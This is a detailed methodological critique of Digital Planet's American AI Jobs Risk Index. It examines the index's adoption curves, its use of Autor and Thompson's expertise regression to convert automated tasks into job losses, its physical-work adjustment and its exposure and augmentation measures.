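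Survey data allow a rough check. If the top activity was 25% automated in August 2025, when Anthropic collected the Claude conversations, it would have reached 41% by May 2026 at the five-year pace and 68% at the two-year pace. In the survey rounds that Bick and colleagues ran over those months, no detailed work activity had an adoption rate above 70%. For an activity to be 68% automated, about 70% of workers would have to use AI for it and hand over nearly all of the work. The two-year pace therefore looks too fast for the early part of the curve, if the 25% is right. The five-year pace is easier to reconcile with the survey.

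Digital Planet calls its findings "a structured view of plausible futures, not a forecast". It thinks a slow start followed by acceleration is possible, and calls this pattern a J-curve. The calculation doesn't reproduce this pattern for the occupations at the top of the ranking. A task that starts at 25% is already on the steep part of the model's curve and gains 46 of its eventual 73 percentage points in the first 2 units. Tasks that start at 2.5% begin slowly and reach only 16% after 2 units. If the J-curve is right, writers and programmers would lose jobs later than the model implies, even if the final totals were correct.

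### How fast capability has moved

AI has improved a great deal since Anthropic and Microsoft collected their chatbot records. Digital Planet says its faster scenario could result from, for example, a pickup in agentic AI, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

One test of such systems, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), measures how many freelance projects AI can complete without help. Its 240 projects come mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared the AI's version with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equally good.

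In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables and missing or incomplete parts in 36%. Failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. The successful projects were mostly cheap and made up only 1.2% of the total value.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

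On Digital Planet's logistic scale, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is 3.3 units. At that pace, a 5-unit rise would take about 20 months, slightly less than the short end of the two-to-five-year horizon. The estimate is imprecise because the starting score rests on so few projects. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that newer models produced better work, though almost all of it still failed, so many of the failures behind the 2.5% score may have been near misses that a moderate improvement could turn into successes. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that a 5-unit move is too large for the technology itself to achieve.

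### Why capability and adoption can diverge

It is unclear whether Digital Planet's curve represents capability or adoption. The methodology applies the logistic path to a task's "capacity to be automated", which is a matter of capability, but the main report calls the scenarios adoption paths, and the starting levels come from records of use. A rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index supports projecting a large increase in capability, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly employers will hand over the work.

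Part of the gap comes from reliability. A client who gave every project to an agent with a 41% success rate would get unacceptable work more often than not, and would have to check each result to find the good ones. The evaluators needed about 11 minutes per check, and they could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version, which an employer who has replaced the professional doesn't have.

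The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief contained enough information to finish the work, and they left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. In an ordinary job, finding out what a client or manager wants can be a large part of the work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical work and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so its score is not an estimate of the share of tasks in the economy that AI could take over.

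Even when a system is reliable, a firm has to connect it to company data, protect that data, redesign the work around it and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework*, the company's chief economist writes that capabilities have risen at unprecedented speed since 2024, but that the overall effect on the labour market remains uneven because of the usual frictions in adopting a technology. OpenAI has more commercial reason to stress the speed of progress than the delay in adoption.

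The Carnegie Endowment's overview of the AI jobs debate divides experts by when they expect AI to complete many work tasks reliably. Some expect it within five to ten years. Others, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, expect it to take more than ten because of brittle systems, unusual cases and organisational friction. Both horizons are longer than the index's two to five years. The jump on the Remote Labor Index counts against the slower group's view of the technology, but a new model doesn't remove organisational friction.

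Employers can also act before the technology is ready. A firm that expects AI to take over junior work next year may stop hiring juniors now, and Digital Planet cites surveys in which business leaders plan to use AI to reduce hiring. Job losses could then come earlier than measures of automated tasks would indicate. Estimating the pace would require repeated measurements of how much work employers hand over to AI in each occupation, and the index has only one measurement as a starting point.

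## How automated tasks become lost jobs

The index converts each occupation's projected level of automation into a number of lost jobs. If AI does half of an occupation's work, employers don't necessarily need half as many people. Customers may want more of the work once it is cheaper, and the remaining tasks may suit different workers. Digital Planet took its conversion from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), a study of how American occupations changed over the four decades in which computers took over much routine work.

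### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson begin with two occupations that computers transformed, with very different results. Accounting clerks used to spend much of their time recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, while stock and inventory clerks compiled inventories and computed prices. Software could do many of these tasks, so the two jobs would score similarly on a measure of exposure.

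| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |

The proposed explanation is that software took over simpler parts of the accounting clerks' job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that take training to solve. Fewer people could do the remaining job, so employment fell and pay rose. For inventory clerks, the explanation is that software took over the harder tasks, such as flagging items below a government support price, and left counting, stocking and weighing. More people could do that job, so employment rose and pay fell.

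The theory behind this has two main assumptions. People can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. For example, someone who can file expense claims but can't draft contracts can't work as a lawyer at a firm that needs lawyers to do both. If a machine drafts the contracts, people no longer need that skill to enter.

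Losing tasks also directly reduces the amount of work to do. Autor and Thompson treat a change in the number of tasks as a shift in the demand for workers, and a change in expertise as a shift in the supply of people who qualify. If AI takes over an occupation's most expert tasks, employers need less work from people, but more people qualify to do the work that remains.

Two occupations are too few to establish a theory, and other explanations also fit what happened in them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because demand for bookkeeping didn't keep up with productivity. Online shopping probably created work for inventory clerks regardless of how their tasks changed. A comparison across the whole economy provides better evidence.

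### Comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018

That comparison covers 303 occupations, with figures on jobs and pay for 1980 and 2018. The task descriptions come from the government's 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles and the 2018 edition of its successor, O*NET.

The two sources rarely describe the same task in the same words. To match them, Autor and Thompson used an embedding model, which converts each description into a list of 1,536 numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. For file clerks, operating a keypunch machine was removed and entering data into computer systems was added. They checked 600 proposed matches by hand to decide how close a match had to be.

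They then used regressions to estimate how strongly each of several factors was associated with an occupation's employment growth when the others stayed the same. Among occupations with the same change in expertise, those that gained tasks grew faster than those that lost them. Among occupations with the same change in the number of tasks, those whose expertise rose grew more slowly.

### The job-loss formula

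Digital Planet uses the regression that combines added and removed tasks into one net figure and excludes four outlying occupations. Only one result fits that description, and it is based on 299 occupations.

| | Coefficient | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in expertise, in standard deviations | −0.589 | 0.184 |
| Net change in tasks, as a share | 1.296 | 0.485 |

The journal version of Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* contains the same four numbers as the working paper of June 2025. Because the regression explains the logarithm of employment, the formula for an occupation is

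remaining employment = exp(−0.589 × expertise change + 1.296 × task change)

Here exp means e raised to the power in brackets, and remaining employment is a share of today's employment. The unit for the expertise change is the spread of expertise across occupations. The task change is negative when an occupation loses work, so it is −0.5 if AI takes over half of it.

| Half the work automated and expertise... | Calculation | Job loss |
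| --- | --- | --- |
| falls by 0.3 standard deviations | exp(0.177 − 0.648) | 38% |
| stays the same | exp(−0.648) | 48% |
| rises by 0.3 standard deviations | exp(−0.177 − 0.648) | 56% |

The amount of work automated usually matters most, but expertise can make a considerable difference. An occupation is safer in this formula if AI automates its hardest tasks than if it automates its easiest ones. The formula counts a job as surviving even if somebody with less training and lower pay now does it.

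The same study has an equation for pay, which the index doesn't use. By its main estimates, pay in an occupation that lost half its tasks and 0.3 standard deviations of expertise would fall by about 20% relative to other occupations. The part due to lost tasks is uncertain, because the estimate for lost tasks alone isn't clearly different from zero. The index's income figure covers only jobs that disappear, not any pay cuts for people who keep theirs.

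The employment estimates are imprecise too. The 95% confidence interval for the task coefficient runs from about 0.35 to 2.25. If half the work is automated and expertise is unchanged, employment could therefore fall by 16% to 67%. The index's range of 2.7 to 19.5 million jobs includes none of this uncertainty.

Digital Planet chose this regression because it was the only one in which both coefficients had a p-value of 0.01 or less. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. The equivalent regression on all 303 occupations missed the cutoff, with a p-value of about 0.011 for expertise. That difference is a weak reason to prefer one regression over the other, since a low p-value doesn't make a coefficient better for forecasting.

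The choice also excludes telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators and operators of lathes and milling machines. Employment in these four occupations collapsed, almost certainly through a mixture of automation and foreign trade according to Autor and Thompson, who excluded them as an exploratory check. They are therefore some of the most relevant cases for predicting which occupations will lose many jobs to AI. However, excluding them changes the estimate little. The regression with all 303 occupations would put the job loss at 51% instead of 48% when half the work is automated.

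### The rule of 0.75

Digital Planet's rule of thumb is that each percentage point of automation reduces employment by 0.75 percentage points. The methodology doesn't derive this figure, and its formula doesn't have a constant ratio between automation and job loss.

| Work automated | Job loss by the formula, expertise unchanged | Job loss by the 0.75 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 8% |
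| 25% | 28% | 19% |
| 50% | 48% | 38% |
| 75% | 62% | 56% |
| 100% | 73% | 75% |

The formula predicts the largest job losses from the first tasks automated. An occupation that loses 10% of its work loses 12% of its workers, which is hard to explain by automation alone. Occupations that lost tasks after 1980 may also have been declining for other reasons, and the coefficient may reflect some of that decline. The formula also predicts that an occupation with no work left for people would keep 27% of its jobs, which no employer would do. This happens because the formula uses an exponential curve, which flattens as more work is lost and never reaches zero.

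The 0.75 is probably an average over the index's final results for many occupations. Those results include falls in expertise and the reduction for physical work, which both lower job loss for a given level of automation. Historians, for example, are at the top of the Fletcher School's automation ranking, with 67% of their tasks automated. With unchanged expertise, the formula would give them a job loss of 58%. But the highest loss in the index is 57%, for writers and authors, so one of these two adjustments must have lowered the figure for historians.

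The rule summarizes the formula reasonably well for heavily automated occupations, but it can mislead for lightly automated ones. If expertise is unchanged, the formula gives a 10% job loss when AI does 8% of the work and a 40% loss when it does 39%, whereas the rule puts those losses at 13% and 53% of the work. The index uses the same two levels of job loss to define its 33 "tipping point" occupations, so anyone using the rule to judge how close an occupation is to either level could be far off.

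### A different measure of expertise

The coefficient of −0.589 is for an unusual measure of expertise, in which Autor and Thompson score a task by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. They reason that people use a technical word only when plain wording would take much longer. The word "conduit" in an electrician's task list therefore suggests that the job requires knowledge most people lack.

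The expertise scores are based on word frequencies from a guide to texts that American students read, from fourth grade to college. A word counts as more expert if it is rare and mostly appears in one subject. "Elasticity" scores higher than "pernicious" because, although both are rare, "elasticity" turns up mainly in economics and "pernicious" appears in writing about many subjects. Some everyday words, such as "mop", are also uncommon in schoolbooks and would make simple tasks look expert, so the researchers corrected the scores with a list of 3,000 words that fourth graders know. A task's score is the average over its words, and an occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

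This method is crude, but its expertise scores predict pay better than one might expect. In 2018, occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid roughly 36% more (about 31 log points). Expertise also predicted pay among occupations whose workers had similar education. The method does badly for managers, because O*NET describes their tasks in plain, vague phrases such as "improve efficiency".

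Digital Planet replaced this measure with one of its own:

1. An embedding model turns each O*NET task description into 384 numbers.
2. A regression uses those numbers to predict the Job Zone of the occupation that the task belongs to. Job Zones are O*NET's five levels of preparation, from little or none to extensive education, training and experience.
3. The predicted Job Zone becomes the task's expertise score.
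4. For each occupation, the index averages the scores before and after automation, giving less weight to tasks that AI has mostly taken over. It divides the difference by the standard deviation across occupations.

The new measure is closer to the everyday meaning of expertise, and it should rate managers more accurately, since vague phrases that often appear in highly qualified jobs will get high scores. But a coefficient estimated with one measure doesn't automatically apply to another, even when both are in standard deviations. Word rarity evidently measures something quite different from years of education. In Autor and Thompson's data, dental assistants are about two standard deviations above average in expertise, while social workers are close to the average. Job Zones would rank social workers higher. In 1980, workers with a postgraduate degree worked in occupations that averaged only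 half a standard deviation more expertise than those of workers who hadn't finished high school.

Another problem is that the training data gives every task in an occupation the same Job Zone, although the formula has to distinguish the occupation's hard tasks from its easy ones. A surgeon's paperwork and operations both enter the regression as work at the highest level. Digital Planet expects this noise to average out over tens of thousands of tasks, since paperwork also appears in jobs that require fewer qualifications. That should happen for generic tasks such as filing, but it is less likely for easy tasks with specialised wording, because similar wording appears in the training data only for jobs that require high qualifications.

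The methodology doesn't compare the two measures or estimate a new coefficient for the second one, though either would be possible because the original task descriptions are public. An error of 0.3 standard deviations in the measured change in expertise would shift the projected loss for a half-automated occupation by about 10 percentage points.

### Larger changes in less time

Autor and Thompson express their variables as changes per decade. The index can still apply their coefficients to total changes, because dividing both employment growth and task change by the number of decades leaves the slope between them the same. The task data start three years before the employment data, but that could change the slope by only about 7%.

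A more serious difficulty is that the index applies its historical coefficients to occupations that lose as much as two thirds of their work in two to five years, and the historical changes were much smaller. In the published plots, net task change ranges from a loss of about 8% per decade to a gain of about 8%. Even at the fastest rate of loss shown, an occupation would have lost only about a third of its tasks in four decades. The historical data therefore provide little or no evidence on whether the relationship still holds for such large, rapid losses.

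The speed of automation could make the estimated job losses too high or too low. The coefficients describe where employment ended up after four decades, so using them for a short horizon assumes that the whole adjustment happens almost at once. Over four decades, an occupation can shrink as people retire and young workers choose other careers. To make the same adjustment in a few years, employers would need to cut hiring sharply or dismiss people, and many might wait, which would make losses smaller than estimated. But losses could also be larger, because rapid automation might not give an occupation the time that slow change does to find new customers and new uses for its workers.

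The two studies also count lost work differently. The historical data records only whether a task is on the list. File clerks kept records in both 1977 and 2018, so the task counts as retained, even though software did part of the work by 2018. The index counts a record-keeping task that is 60% automated as 60% gone. Losses on the historical task lists therefore probably understate how much work was automated. If so, the coefficient is too high for the index, and each unit of automated work should lead to fewer job losses than it implies.

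Random errors in matching old and new task descriptions, on the other hand, usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true effect of losing a task could be larger than 1.296 implies. There is no good way to tell from the published results which error is greater.

Autor and Thompson think their framework applies to AI. They write that nothing in the theory is specific to computers and that it could apply equally well to the First Industrial Revolution. But they call their estimates "illustrative rather than definitive" because they rest on a coarse set of occupations over a fairly short period. The framework supports the index's decision to consider which tasks AI automates, as well as how many, but Autor and Thompson don't offer the coefficients as a tool for forecasting job losses.

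### Relative change and the national total

The regression compares occupations within the same broad group, such as clerical work or the professions. Its coefficients show how much faster or slower an occupation grew than others in its group when its tasks changed differently. They don't show what would happen to total employment if many occupations lost tasks together.

Suppose an economy has two occupations with 100 workers each, and AI takes over half the work in one of them. If expertise is unchanged, the formula implies that this occupation should end up with about 52% as many workers as the other. That ratio is compatible with very different numbers of workers in each occupation.

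| | Occupation that loses tasks | Other occupation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After, if the other occupation stays the same size | 52 | 100 | 152 |
| After, if everyone finds work in one of the two | 69 | 131 | 200 |

The index uses the assumption in the middle row for every occupation. It treats a decline relative to other occupations as a decline from today's level, then adds up the losses. Even the gross loss in the affected occupation differs, at 48 jobs in one case and 31 in the other, so calling the total a gross loss doesn't solve the problem.

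A regression of this kind also has a constant, which captures growth common to all occupations, and separate terms for the 12 broad groups. If every occupation lost a tenth of its tasks, the effect would appear in the constant, not in the task coefficient. If all professional occupations lost work at once, much of the effect would appear in the term for professionals. The index leaves these terms out. This is understandable, because growth rates from 1980 to 2018 aren't a forecast for the late 2020s, but the remaining coefficients don't measure shared effects.

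Comparisons across the broad groups suggest a stronger link between tasks and jobs. Without the group terms or expertise, the task coefficient is 3.57, nearly three times the one in the index. With that coefficient, losing half the tasks would mean losing 83% of jobs. Other differences between the groups probably explain much of the difference in coefficients. Factory work, for example, lost both tasks and jobs while imports were growing. Still, AI is likely to affect whole groups of white-collar occupations, and the smaller coefficient may not be the right one for that case.

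In Autor and Thompson's model, the number of workers is fixed and everyone has a job. Automation moves people between occupations and changes what they earn, but total employment can't fall. Because the model assumes constant employment, it isn't evidence against national job losses, and it gives no theoretical support for adding the occupational losses together. The index's total of 9.3 million depends on a separate assumption that people who leave or never enter a shrinking occupation don't add to employment in the others.

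The formula is easier to defend as an estimate of relative changes in employment between occupations. Given the projected automation, it can estimate roughly how much programming employment is likely to fall relative to nursing. A national total would require estimates of how total spending responds to cheaper services and how quickly displaced workers find other jobs.

### Correlation and cause

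The coefficients are correlations between changes in tasks and changes in employment. Losing tasks might have caused an occupation to shrink, but the decline might also have come first, leading employers to merge the occupation with other jobs or the people who write official descriptions to stop listing minor duties. An outside event, such as competition from imports, could also have caused both.

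Autor and Thompson tried to get closer to cause and effect by focusing on routine tasks, which computers were especially likely to take over. Of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018, 66% were routine, compared with 17% of those that appeared. For each occupation, they calculated how it would have changed if it had lost every routine task on its 1977 list. This hypothetical change depends only on the 1977 list, so later events can't have influenced it. They then checked whether it predicted employment.

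The results partly support the theory about expertise. Employment fell behind in occupations that stood to become more expert, but only after the researchers excluded the four outliers. With them included, the effect was close to zero. The researchers found no clear effect of the amount of work on employment, with or without the outliers.

This is a problem for the index, because the amount of work automated accounts for most of its projected job losses. However, the test was too weak to count strongly against the formula. Having many routine tasks in 1977 predicted only a small net loss of tasks by 2018, so even if the index's coefficient of 1.296 were exactly right, the expected effect would be about −0.06. The estimate was 0.04, with a standard error of 0.17, so the test couldn't have distinguished an effect of −0.06 from zero. It is plausible that less work leads to fewer workers, but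 the formula's main coefficient still lacks causal evidence.

The regression also explains only about 45% of the variation in employment growth across occupations, and most of that comes from the broad groups. In a nearly identical sample, the groups accounted for about 41%, with task data adding almost nothing. Changes in tasks and expertise add only a few percentage points. Even if AI affected jobs exactly as computers did, other influences would move employment in many occupations far from the index's projections.

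### New tasks and new jobs

In the historical data, occupations gained tasks as well as lost them. For example, photographers began editing digital images, and typists began sending documents electronically. The index uses a coefficient estimated from net changes in tasks but sets the number of added tasks to zero for every occupation.

Between 1977 and 2018, for example, file clerks lost 13% of their tasks, and new ones came to make up 5% of the list. The lost tasks were simple, so removing them raised the average expertise of the clerks' work by 0.23 standard deviations, but the new tasks were even simpler and lowered it by 0.28.

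| | Task change | Expertise change | Employment change by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed tasks only | −13% | +0.23 | −26% |
| Removed and added tasks | −8% | −0.05 | −7% |

The index counts only the tasks removed, which makes the predicted decline more than three times as large. Not every occupation would show such a gap, and new tasks that require expertise could make an occupation harder to enter, offsetting part of the benefit. But if an occupation loses half its tasks and new ones come to make up a fifth of its list, the formula gives a loss of 32%, compared with 48% when only removals are counted, assuming the expertise required stays the same.

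The added tasks seem to reflect real changes in what people do for a living, rather than old tasks under new names. Autor and Thompson checked this against data from an earlier study by Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller, which tracks when new job titles enter the Census Bureau's index of occupations and is independent of the task descriptions. Each extra percentage point of new tasks in an occupation went along with about 4.5% more new titles. The new tasks also involved a different kind of work from the tasks that disappeared, with 77% of the new tasks classified as abstract (mainly thinking and problem-solving).

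Digital Planet leaves out new jobs because it considers the evidence too weak, and the historical estimates give this some support. When Autor and Thompson separate added from removed tasks, the coefficient for added tasks is 0.88 with a standard error of 0.82, so the effect on employment could be large or nonexistent. The coefficient for removed tasks is more precise, at −1.42 with a standard error of 0.56. Someone relying only on the more precise estimates could reasonably use the removals alone. That would give a loss of 51% with half the tasks gone and expertise unchanged, close to the index's 48%.

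But leaving something out because its size is uncertain amounts to assuming it is zero, and the best estimate isn't zero. The reason given also concerns new jobs in the economy, such as occupations that don't exist yet. A gross estimate can fairly exclude those because they don't change how many jobs an existing occupation loses, but new tasks within that occupation do. If programmers spend some of the time they save on checking AI-written code, their employers need more of them than the index assumes.

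The short horizon is a better defence of the index's approach. File clerks took on their new tasks over four decades, and AI may remove work much faster than employers can create more. Some new tasks will come quickly, though, because people start checking and correcting AI output as soon as they use it. A future edition could test how much this matters by running the calculation with several rates of task creation, as the index already does with several rates of adoption.

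## Which occupations rank highest and lowest

As a last adjustment before ranking the occupations, Digital Planet lowers the projected losses for jobs that involve physical work. This compensates for work activities defined so broadly that a single activity covers both a bailiff's announcements and a copywriter's headlines.

### The reduction for physical work

The adjustment uses five O*NET measures, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

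| O*NET measure | Occupations that rate high |
| --- | --- |
| General physical activities, such as climbing and lifting | Lifeguards, dancers, physical therapist assistants |
| Handling and moving objects | Team assemblers, embalmers, library assistants |
| Controlling machines and processes | Nuclear reactor operators, anesthesiologists |
| Operating vehicles or equipment | Truck drivers, bus drivers |
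| Little time spent sitting | Short-order cooks, bakers, crossing guards |

The first four ratings measure how important the activity is to the occupation. For the fifth, Digital Planet subtracts O*NET's rating for time spent sitting from 6, so jobs with the least sitting score highest. Digital Planet keeps only the highest of the five ratings, so a truck driver who sits all day still counts as doing physical work because of the driving.

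The physicality coefficient is

1 − (highest rating − 1) ÷ 5

and a lower coefficient gives an occupation more protection. Occupations with a coefficient of at least 0.75 keep their whole projected loss. From 0.5 up to 0.75 they keep two thirds, from 0.25 up to 0.5 one third, and below 0.25 nothing.

This formula seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts 1 from a rating between 1 and 5, then divides by 5, which gives a scale from 0 to 0.8 instead of the 0 to 1 stated in the methodology. Dividing by 4 would give the intended scale and put many occupations in a different band.

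| Highest rating | Loss kept when dividing by 5 | Loss kept when dividing by 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | All | Two thirds |
| 3.2 | Two thirds | One third |
| 4.5 | One third | None |
| 4.9 | None | None |

The difference may matter most for office jobs, because their projected losses are large. For example, an office job with a sitting rating of 3.8 out of 5 and no other physical demands has a highest rating of 2.2. If the job-loss formula projects a 45% loss for that job, dividing by 5 leaves the loss at 45%, while dividing by 4 reduces it to 30%. For a manual job with a projected loss of 3%, the result is either 1% or zero.

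Neither the main report nor Digital Planet's appendix makes clear which divisor the authors used, and "divide by 5" may be an error only in the write-up. The number of exact zeros in the downloadable occupation-level data could help show which one they used. Dividing by 5 makes the adjustment remove the whole loss only for occupations rated above 4.75, while dividing by 4 does so for every occupation rated above 4 and should therefore produce many more zeros.

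The adjustment is crude with either divisor. Because it works in bands, a small difference in ratings can have a large effect. The documented formula cuts the loss by a third for an occupation rated 3.5 and by two thirds for one rated 3.6. The reduction also applies to the whole job. A teacher who stands for most of the day gets the same proportional reduction for writing lesson plans as for supervising a playground. Digital Planet assumes that time not spent sitting goes to tasks that need a physical presence, but people can also stand while they explain, sell or advise. Rating each task for physical effort would fix the bailiff problem more directly, because it would reduce the loss for the announcement in court but not for the bailiff's paperwork.

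The American AI Jobs Risk Index exempts only legislators by name. It doesn't exempt judges, even though market forces don't determine their number either.

### The top and bottom of the ranking

| Occupation | Projected job loss, median scenario |
| --- | --- |
| Writers and authors | 57% |
| Computer programmers | 55% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 55% |
| Editors | 54% |
| Web developers | 46% |
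| Public relations specialists | 37% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 35% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 35% |
| Management analysts | 31% |
| Financial analysts | 25% |
| Roofers, orderlies, dishwashers | under 1% |

These are selected occupations, not the top ten. Digital Planet also places database architects, operations research analysts and statisticians near the top. The figures for editors, web developers and the media and marketing occupations come from Search Engine Journal. The figures for management and financial analysts come from Chakravorti's (2026) Fortune commentary, *The prophet of the ‘Wired Belt’ says capitalism is finally eating itself*, which gives them to one decimal place (30.8% and 24.8%).

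The method is far too imprecise to justify the decimals. Some errors, such as a job-loss formula that overstates the effect of losing tasks, would affect all occupations and leave their order much the same. Errors in the chatbot data are more likely to change the order. For example, the index counts much of the editing that other workers do with chatbots as editors' work, so editors' 54% is probably too high relative to the other occupations near the top. A gap of two or three points between occupations means very little, but the gap between programmers and roofers is much too large to come from errors of this kind.

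The 67% that The Fletcher School gives for historians belongs to a different list, because it is a share of tasks, not of jobs.

Autor and Thompson, the economists whose formula produces these percentages, are more cautious about naming winners and losers. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), their essay on how AI could change the value of expertise, says in its introduction that it is "very difficult to know which occupations will thrive or struggle".

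### Where most of the losses are

Half of the 9.3 million projected job losses come from 26 occupations, and a quarter come from eight. Those eight would lose an average of roughly 290,000 jobs each, compared with about 6,000 for each of the 758 occupations outside the 26.

The number of jobs an occupation loses depends on its size as well as its percentage loss. An occupation of a million people with a 30% loss would lose 300,000 jobs, while one of 50,000 people with a 57% loss would lose fewer than 30,000. Software developers, management analysts and market research analysts therefore account for the most lost income, although writers and authors have the highest rate of job loss.

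Digital Planet concludes that governments and businesses can target their help very precisely. A short list does make planning easier, but some of the concentration of job losses has nothing to do with AI. A few large occupations employ a big share of all workers, so they would account for much of the total loss even if every occupation lost the same percentage of its jobs. The 26 are also the occupations that would lose the most jobs, which may not be the ones whose workers would have the most trouble finding new work.

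At the other end, the report describes 38% of American workers as "AI-proof", or about 57 million of the 151 million in the analysis. It doesn't define the term, though The Fletcher School uses it alongside occupations with projected losses below 1%. The report calls these the country's lowest-paid jobs and "the near-poverty zone", but it doesn't give a wage for the group. As a rough guide, its industry figures imply average pay of about $40,000 a year in accommodation and food services, the sector with the lowest projected loss, compared with $66,000 across all jobs in the analysis. Some protected jobs pay well, since the reduction for physical work also covers anesthesiologists and nuclear reactor operators.

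The label "AI-proof" is also partly an assumption. When the adjustment multiplies an occupation's loss by zero, the result is zero however fast AI improves or spreads, including in the faster scenario. The starting data come from chatbots, so they contain little about robots or self-driving vehicles. The index can therefore support the claim that chatbots will probably not replace many dishwashers in the next few years, but it can't rule out that other forms of AI will.

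### The exposure score

Digital Planet separately ranks 757 occupations by exposure, but doesn't use this ranking in its job-loss figures. The ranking is based on three sets of ratings produced by quite different procedures.

- Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 rate how far language models could speed up work, and Digital Planet uses the average.
- Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) used a set of criteria to score how suitable each of O*NET's 2,069 detailed work activities is for machine learning.
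- Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, scored occupations by the abilities they require, such as reasoning or eyesight.

The third approach rates accountants as more exposed than mathematical technicians, although both jobs need a similar level of cognitive ability. Felten and colleagues attribute the difference to the other abilities each job needs. For accountants, 90.6% of these are sensory, compared with 52.6% for the technicians, whose work depends more on physical abilities and coordination. AI was already good at perception tasks such as recognising images, so jobs that rely on the senses scored higher. That made sense for the AI of the time, but sensory ability has little to do with why an accountant might use a chatbot.

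Digital Planet combines the ratings as

exposure = (0.751 × Eloundou + 0.590 × Brynjolfsson + 0.296 × Felten) ÷ 1.637

The weights come from principal component analysis. Each occupation can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis for each set of ratings. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the weights describe that direction. They are a reasonable choice for reducing three ratings to one number while keeping as much as possible of the differences between occupations.

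The weights don't show that Eloundou's ratings are two and a half times as informative about AI as Felten's. They were calculated without data on AI use, employment or pay, so they don't reflect how well each measure predicts any of these. A measure with more widely spread scores also gets a larger weight unless all three are first put on a common scale, and the methodology doesn't mention doing so. According to the methodology, the weights reflect the authors' belief that Eloundou's ratings offer the best insight. That belief may be sound, but the calculation isn't evidence for it.

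A better test of a combined score is whether it predicts what happens to workers. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) compared several exposure measures with monthly unemployment insurance records from each US state for 2010 to 2020. Individual measures predicted little, but a combination did much better. This supports Digital Planet's decision to combine measures, though not its particular weights. The records also end before chatbots came into wide use.

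Missing ratings are another weakness. Eloundou's ratings cover 91% of occupations, Brynjolfsson's 70% and Felten's 67%. An occupation with ratings of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, in that order, would have a combined score of 0.62, but if only the first rating existed, it would score 0.80. Two occupations may therefore rank some way apart mainly because different ratings were available for them.

The two rankings put similar kinds of jobs near the top, but in a different order.

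| Occupation | Exposure score | Exposure rank | Projected job loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web and digital interface designers | 100 | 1 | 55% |
| Web developers | 98.3 | 2 | 46% |
| Computer programmers | 97.1 | 4 | 55% |
| News analysts, reporters and journalists | 91.7 | 14 | 35% |
| Writers and authors | not in the top 20 | not in the top 20 | 57% |
| Orderlies | 4.2 | 755 | under 1% |

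Web developers are slightly more exposed than programmers but have a lower projected loss. Journalists are in the top 2% for exposure, but their projected loss is 20 points below that of interface designers. Writers and authors have the highest projected loss but are not in the top 20 for exposure. The two measures differ partly because the exposure score reflects judgements about what AI could do, while the job-loss figures start from what people ask chatbots to do. According to Fortune, historians are second and writers fifth in the ranking that Microsoft's researchers made from the Copilot data. The index also uses those data, so its similar results for these occupations are not independent confirmation.

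The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its own exposure categories and warns users that exposure doesn't imply job loss, productivity gains or any effect on wages.

### Does augmentation lead to displacement?

One of the index's most quoted findings is that the occupations AI helps most also have the highest projected job losses. The Fletcher School calls augmentation a "displacement pipeline" and says that workers become more expendable as AI makes them more efficient. This challenges the common reassurance that people who learn to work with AI will keep their jobs.

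The correlation is weak evidence for that claim, because the two measures share a source. Digital Planet takes its augmentation figures from Anthropic's data on Claude, which also supply half of the automation scores behind the job-loss figures. For example, if people held 1,000 conversations with Claude about coding and 40% were automation, coding would have 400 automated and 600 augmented conversations. If they held 100 about planning events and 60% were automation, event planning would have 60 automated and 40 augmented. Coding would lead on both counts, even though a smaller share of its conversations were automation. An occupation whose tasks come up often in chats will therefore tend to score high on both augmentation and automation.

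The methodology doesn't explain how the index calculates augmentation for each occupation, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But the index probably doesn't use the simple share of each task's conversations that count as augmentation, because a higher share of augmentation means a lower share of automation, which would tend to produce the opposite relationship.

A more basic problem is that the job-loss calculation counts only automated work and leaves out the Claude conversations classed as augmentation, so in the model, helping a worker never removes a job. The losses are also projections, so the correlation compares one estimate with another and includes no information about what happened to workers who used AI.

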